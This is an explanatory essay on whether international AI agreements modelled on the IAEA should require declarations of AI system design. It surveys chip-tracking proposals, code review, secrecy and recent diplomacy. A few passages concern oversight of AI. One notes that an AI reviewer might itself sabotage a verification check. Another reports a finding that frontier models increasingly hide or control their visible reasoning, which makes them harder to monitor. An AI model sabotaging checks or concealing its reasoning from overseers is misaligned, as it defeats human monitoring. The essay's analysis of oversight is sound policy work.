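Most countries must describe their nuclear plants to the IAEA, but no treaty requires any country to describe its AI systems to an international body. Researchers have proposed many agreements on AI, often with the IAEA as a model. In most of them, countries or companies would declare their AI chips and large training runs, but not how the resulting systems work.

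### What countries would declare

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, five include reports on the use of computing power, and four would require developers to get an authority's approval before a training run. No category covers the design of the finished system, partly because the survey deals only with agreements that rely on controlling hardware. One proposal, *A Narrow Path*, comes a little closer, since it would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little computation they use.

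*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements countries could verify. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The report concludes that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Its appendices cover a registry of models and the verification of algorithms.

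Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, started from the nuclear side and assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools for use on AI. The paper discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other open sources | A public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High, because nobody's permission is needed |
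| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and tests | Medium, because it depends on companies' goodwill |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no authority exists to demand it |

None of the three involves design information. Krawec does recommend pressing developers to publish more about training runs, updates and significant changes to their models. That would be a partial design declaration, but voluntary and public.

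### Why most proposals start with chips

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, seal them and measure their electricity use. Harack and colleagues consider them easier to control than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. An algorithm may be an idea that an engineer can remember and take to another company. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory.

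What a country has to declare also depends on what the agreement regulates. If the agreement limits computation, inspectors need to know how many chips ran and for how long, and the network's structure matters little. Inspectors need design information if the agreement requires something of the system itself, such as a working shutdown mechanism, because they have to find the mechanism before they can test it.

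### Reviewing the code used in training

The proposal that covers design in the most depth is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher had earlier helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Such a halt would have to cover research as well as chips, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware. The paper lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including whistleblower schemes, search warrants and sting operations.

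Scher considers reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters one of the most promising options. The developer would submit all the code, and inspectors would check, probably with automated tools, that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The tools could report violations without showing inspectors the code.

A secret laboratory could test many ideas on very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. The proposal therefore relies on the laboratory wanting to try its results on a big cluster, where the review should catch them.

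Inspectors would have to check that the review covered the code that actually ran, perhaps by recomputing parts of the training. They would also have to trust the AI reviewer, which a developer might trick or which might itself sabotage the check. The review covers only training, so it could detect a new learning algorithm but not the payment tool that the benefits office added to its finished assistant.

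Scher also suggests that high-risk laboratories register their research plans in advance. This resembles the early declaration of nuclear plants under modified Code 3.1, although the results of a research project are much harder to predict.

### Whether a design shows what a system can do

According to Krawec, critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually make general points about differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of governments. A narrower criticism, more serious for design declarations, is that inspectors can work out roughly what a nuclear plant can produce from its design but can learn much less about an AI system this way.

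Separative work is the standard measure of uranium enrichment effort. A hypothetical plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each doing one unit of separative work a year, can do 5,000 units a year, roughly enough to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material for one bomb. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Two models with the same number of parameters and amount of training computation can differ greatly because of their data and training methods.

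This also weakens another of Scher's mechanisms, testing models for improvements that the declared inputs do not explain. Nuclear inspectors search for unaccounted-for material in a similar way, but they can calculate how much material a plant should have. Scher acknowledges that researchers have no strong basis for predicting capabilities from inputs, so a surprisingly good score would justify further questions but would not prove a violation.

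Even a full description of the model would not be enough, because results also depend on the software around it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published the scores, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An inspector who read a declaration describing both setups would have known that they differed, but could hardly have predicted a gap of about 30 points.

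The criticism is therefore right about prediction, but the two scores also show why inspectors need to know the design. A test result means little unless they know which setup produced it. With a description of the system layer, a tester can rebuild the declared system and measure what it does. Nuclear inspectors likewise use design information mainly to decide where to measure, and they can't deduce everything from it, as Iran's changing use of Fordow shows.

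### Declaring whether people can read the reasoning

Some facts about a design matter even if they reveal nothing about capability. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can read these steps for signs that the model is cheating or planning something it should not do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

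Two systems with equal test scores could differ a lot in how well people can supervise them. Some of the difference comes from choices that a developer could declare, such as whether the model reasons in text or in internal numbers that nobody can read directly, whether monitors see the full text or a summary, and whether training rewards the model for how its reasoning looks.

To be useful, an entry stating that a model reasons in text would also need to compare the model's scores on hard problems with and without written reasoning, because a model can reason in text but rarely need to. If a model solved 80% of the problems with written reasoning and 75% without it (invented numbers), overseers could not assume that a dangerous plan would show up in the text.

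None of Scher's 28 mechanisms, the measures in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, or the three tools Krawec discusses is a declaration of this kind. Scher's code review might catch a training method that hides reasoning, but only if the agreement restricted such methods. The European Commission came closer in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor, but it asked only after release. Leaving declarations out of the proposals looks like an oversight, because developers already know most of the answers a declaration would require and could give them without revealing much about how to build the model.

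### Secrets

A full design declaration would reveal a great deal about an AI system, and a rival government might read it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, compares the problem to the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have provided reassurance, but inspectors could also have used them to spy. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

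The article describes a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size, and argues that better checking could make such an agreement harder to sustain. An AI system that can spot a forbidden run in a data centre's records can also infer other things from them, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Future systems could infer more from the records inspectors keep today. The inspected country therefore has a reason to release less information, but this leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks.

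The article's remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should learn only whether the country complies, and the country should be able to confirm what they collected, kept and passed on. Automated code review and sealed rooms for recomputation both aim at this. However, whether such filtering could work against a hostile state is conjecture, according to the article.

Filtering suits some declarations better than others. A computer could check whether a run exceeded a limit, or whether the model reasons in text, and report only yes or no. A full account of how a system works can't be reduced to a yes or no, because the details it contains are what the developer needs to keep secret. An international body could perhaps hold a few specific facts and the hashes of the full documents, while the documents stayed in the developer's country.

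Who does the inspecting also matters. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. If the United States and China followed the usual two-country pattern, each would read the other's designs, which would make secrecy an even bigger problem. The War on the Rocks proposal avoids this by giving the records to a jointly governed secretariat.

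### Speed and the shortage of inspectors

The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have not changed much. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, considers it plausible that some dangerous changes to individual systems could take hours, minutes or even seconds.

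Annual visits would miss such changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services as the main method, with visits when something looks wrong. Institutional inspectors already use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. But electricity data would not show that a developer had rewritten a system prompt or removed a filter. To check the system layer, inspectors would need access to the developer's change log and a way to compare it with the running system.

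Experts may be hard to recruit. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years.

The cost of inspectors' salaries alone should not be decisive, because there are few leading developers. Fifty inspectors at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, far less than the billions of dollars that Brundage expects to be invested in each of the largest data centres and models. An international organisation might find it harder to justify paying inspectors many times what their colleagues earn. Scher's automated reviews would reduce the number of people needed, and Brundage hopes for credible AI auditors. Countries would then have to agree on which AI to trust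 with the audit.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem for an agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small they can be before outsiders stop noticing them:

| Size, in H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
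| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The limit of about 10,000 chips comes from a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with concealment, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection.

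Such a facility could do a lot. The strictest of the eight proposals would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. If each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips would reach that limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three days. A site with 1,000 chips, which is much harder to find, would need about a month.

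Tracking new chips from the factory would keep most of them out of hidden sites, but millions of chips already exist. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

A design declaration would not help to find chips at hidden sites, so an agreement meant to stop every dangerous training run could fail however good the declarations are. But governments could still use declarations to learn about the systems that run their hospitals or answer questions from millions of their citizens, because a company cannot sell such a system widely and keep its existence secret.

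### What Iran suggests about an IAEA for AI

Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks that chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he wrote during the bombing of Iran, and concluded that trusted inspectors are not enough to prevent a crisis. He argues that almost everyone accepted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and that this did not stop the war. When inspectors establish that a country broke the rules, other governments still have to decide what to do about it.

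He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. His example for AI is a company that switches off an important safety feature because it slows down automated research. Because this changes the system's design, a declaration covering the system layer would at least make it a clear violation. Inspectors would still have to detect the change, and detection at Fordow probably depended on frequent, unannounced visits.

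Brundage's argument is about how little agreed facts can achieve. With inspectors now shut out of Iran's enrichment plants, the facts are missing too.

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) draws a similar lesson from chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the convention, but Russia's support for Syria in the UN Security Council blocked tougher measures. Powerful allies can also prevent an inspection from starting. Under the convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. Such a trigger could help with suspicious clusters but would probably not detect a disabled safety feature.

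### Where diplomacy stands

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". As the Hindustan Times reported, the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch.

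The call's demand for testing could indirectly require declarations of design, though the call does not mention them. Evaluators can hardly judge a system's risks without knowing its tools, filters and instructions, so a government that took "sufficient access" seriously would have to make developers disclose these details.

In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a registry of security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call. Developers promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the systems, and to build in ways to shut them down, according to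 ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The article lists no promise to describe how the systems work.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, but that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If governments put that requirement into law, companies would have a strong reason to comply.

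At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

In separate talks, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US treasury secretary said the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026)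 noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

To check such a promise, an inspector would have to know where in a weapons system a person gives approval and whether the software can go ahead without it. These are design details of the systems that armies least want to show to outsiders. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.
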